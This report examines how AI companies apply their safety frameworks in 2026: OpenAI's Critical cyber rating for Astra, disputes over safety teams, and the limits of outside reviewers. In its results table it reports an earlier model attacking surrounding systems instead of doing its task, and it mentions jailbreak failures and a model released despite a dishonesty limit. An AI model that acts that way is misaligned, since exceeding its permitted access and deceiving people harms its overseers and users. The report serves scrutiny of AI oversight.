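On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. In expert tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

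| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |

Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in the first test, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring. The zero in the second row is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI has not foreseen. OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident and had put extra effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions.

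OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. But under the framework, the company's own leaders decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

On 17 August, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report the next day, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have sought comment before publishing.

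Both sides agree that senior staff in different areas are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. For the framework, it matters more whether somebody looks at all the risks together, since a model's hacking ability affects how dangerous its misalignment would be. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could do this. The reorganisation would not by itself breach the framework, but it came at a bad time, shortly before the company had to assess its first Critical model.

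### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No threshold is known to have stopped a release at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google came close to a threshold in August 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It released the model with extra safeguards, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4, and continued to study the risk.

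The best-known complaint against Google is that it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests, until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version experimental, but accepting that as a reason for the delay would let a company postpone its safety reporting by changing a product's label.

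xAI's record is worse. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished framework and published one in August. The framework provided no penalty when the company then released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of its own limit on dishonesty. Meta's April 2026 rule on halting development has not yet had a known test.

### Outside reviewers and their limits

Companies have started to let outsiders examine unpublished evidence. METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of this access can vary.

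| Work | Evidence available | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release summary on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of model access | Could review and edit the text |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
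| Assessment of AI research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact any non-public information |
| Resident staff, announced in October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |

METR (2026) approved the final wording of the Mythos 5.1 summary, and Anthropic did not pay for the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. But reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften their criticism without being asked.

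In November, redactions caused a much larger problem for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made the assessment harder to check. METR could still tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing.

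Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could speed up research elsewhere. But it means the public knows least about the most important evidence for the threshold. Redactions had been less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had held back nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports one remedy, a congressional subpoena for the full evidence.

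*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models before METR had reached a conclusion, so METR could report that the check had ended but not what it would have found.

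Reviewers may depend on the company they review even when they take no payment. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the November assessment and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a regulator with a legal right of access would not face the same pressure.

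The newer arrangements address some of these problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. It names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR's six resident staff have company equipment and office space, which should help them notice things that nobody thought to include in a report. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), however, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stresses that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

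OpenAI has invited outside testers to examine models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of autonomy, deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other areas. In November 2026 it went further by announcing embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because the public might learn of a serious flaw found before release only after the model is in use.

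### What a few self-reported cases can show

The number of breaches a company admits is a poor measure of how well it follows its framework. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, which gave critics far more to find than a company that publishes nothing would. Even so, the gap in its classifiers lasted eleven months before it became public, and readers learned about the private estimate only because METR had read both versions. Other companies may have had similar lapses that outsiders haven't seen.

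It is also hard to know how much of the caution came from the frameworks. OpenAI's two-week pause followed a break-in at another company, and the break-in would probably have led to a pause even without a framework. The rating of Astra is better evidence that the frameworks had an effect, since OpenAI's framework gave it a named level to assess and a reason to announce the result. The release of Opus 4 in May 2025 is probably the best evidence, because Anthropic added protections that its policy required even though no incident had forced it to.

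None of these cases shows what a company would do if adequate safeguards were a year away and a competitor was about to release a similar model. Anthropic had its protections ready when it released Opus 4, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. xAI released a model even though its own limit barred the release. The pause at Anthropic that Eadicicco reported could become a harder test if it lasts for months while competitors continue to release new models.
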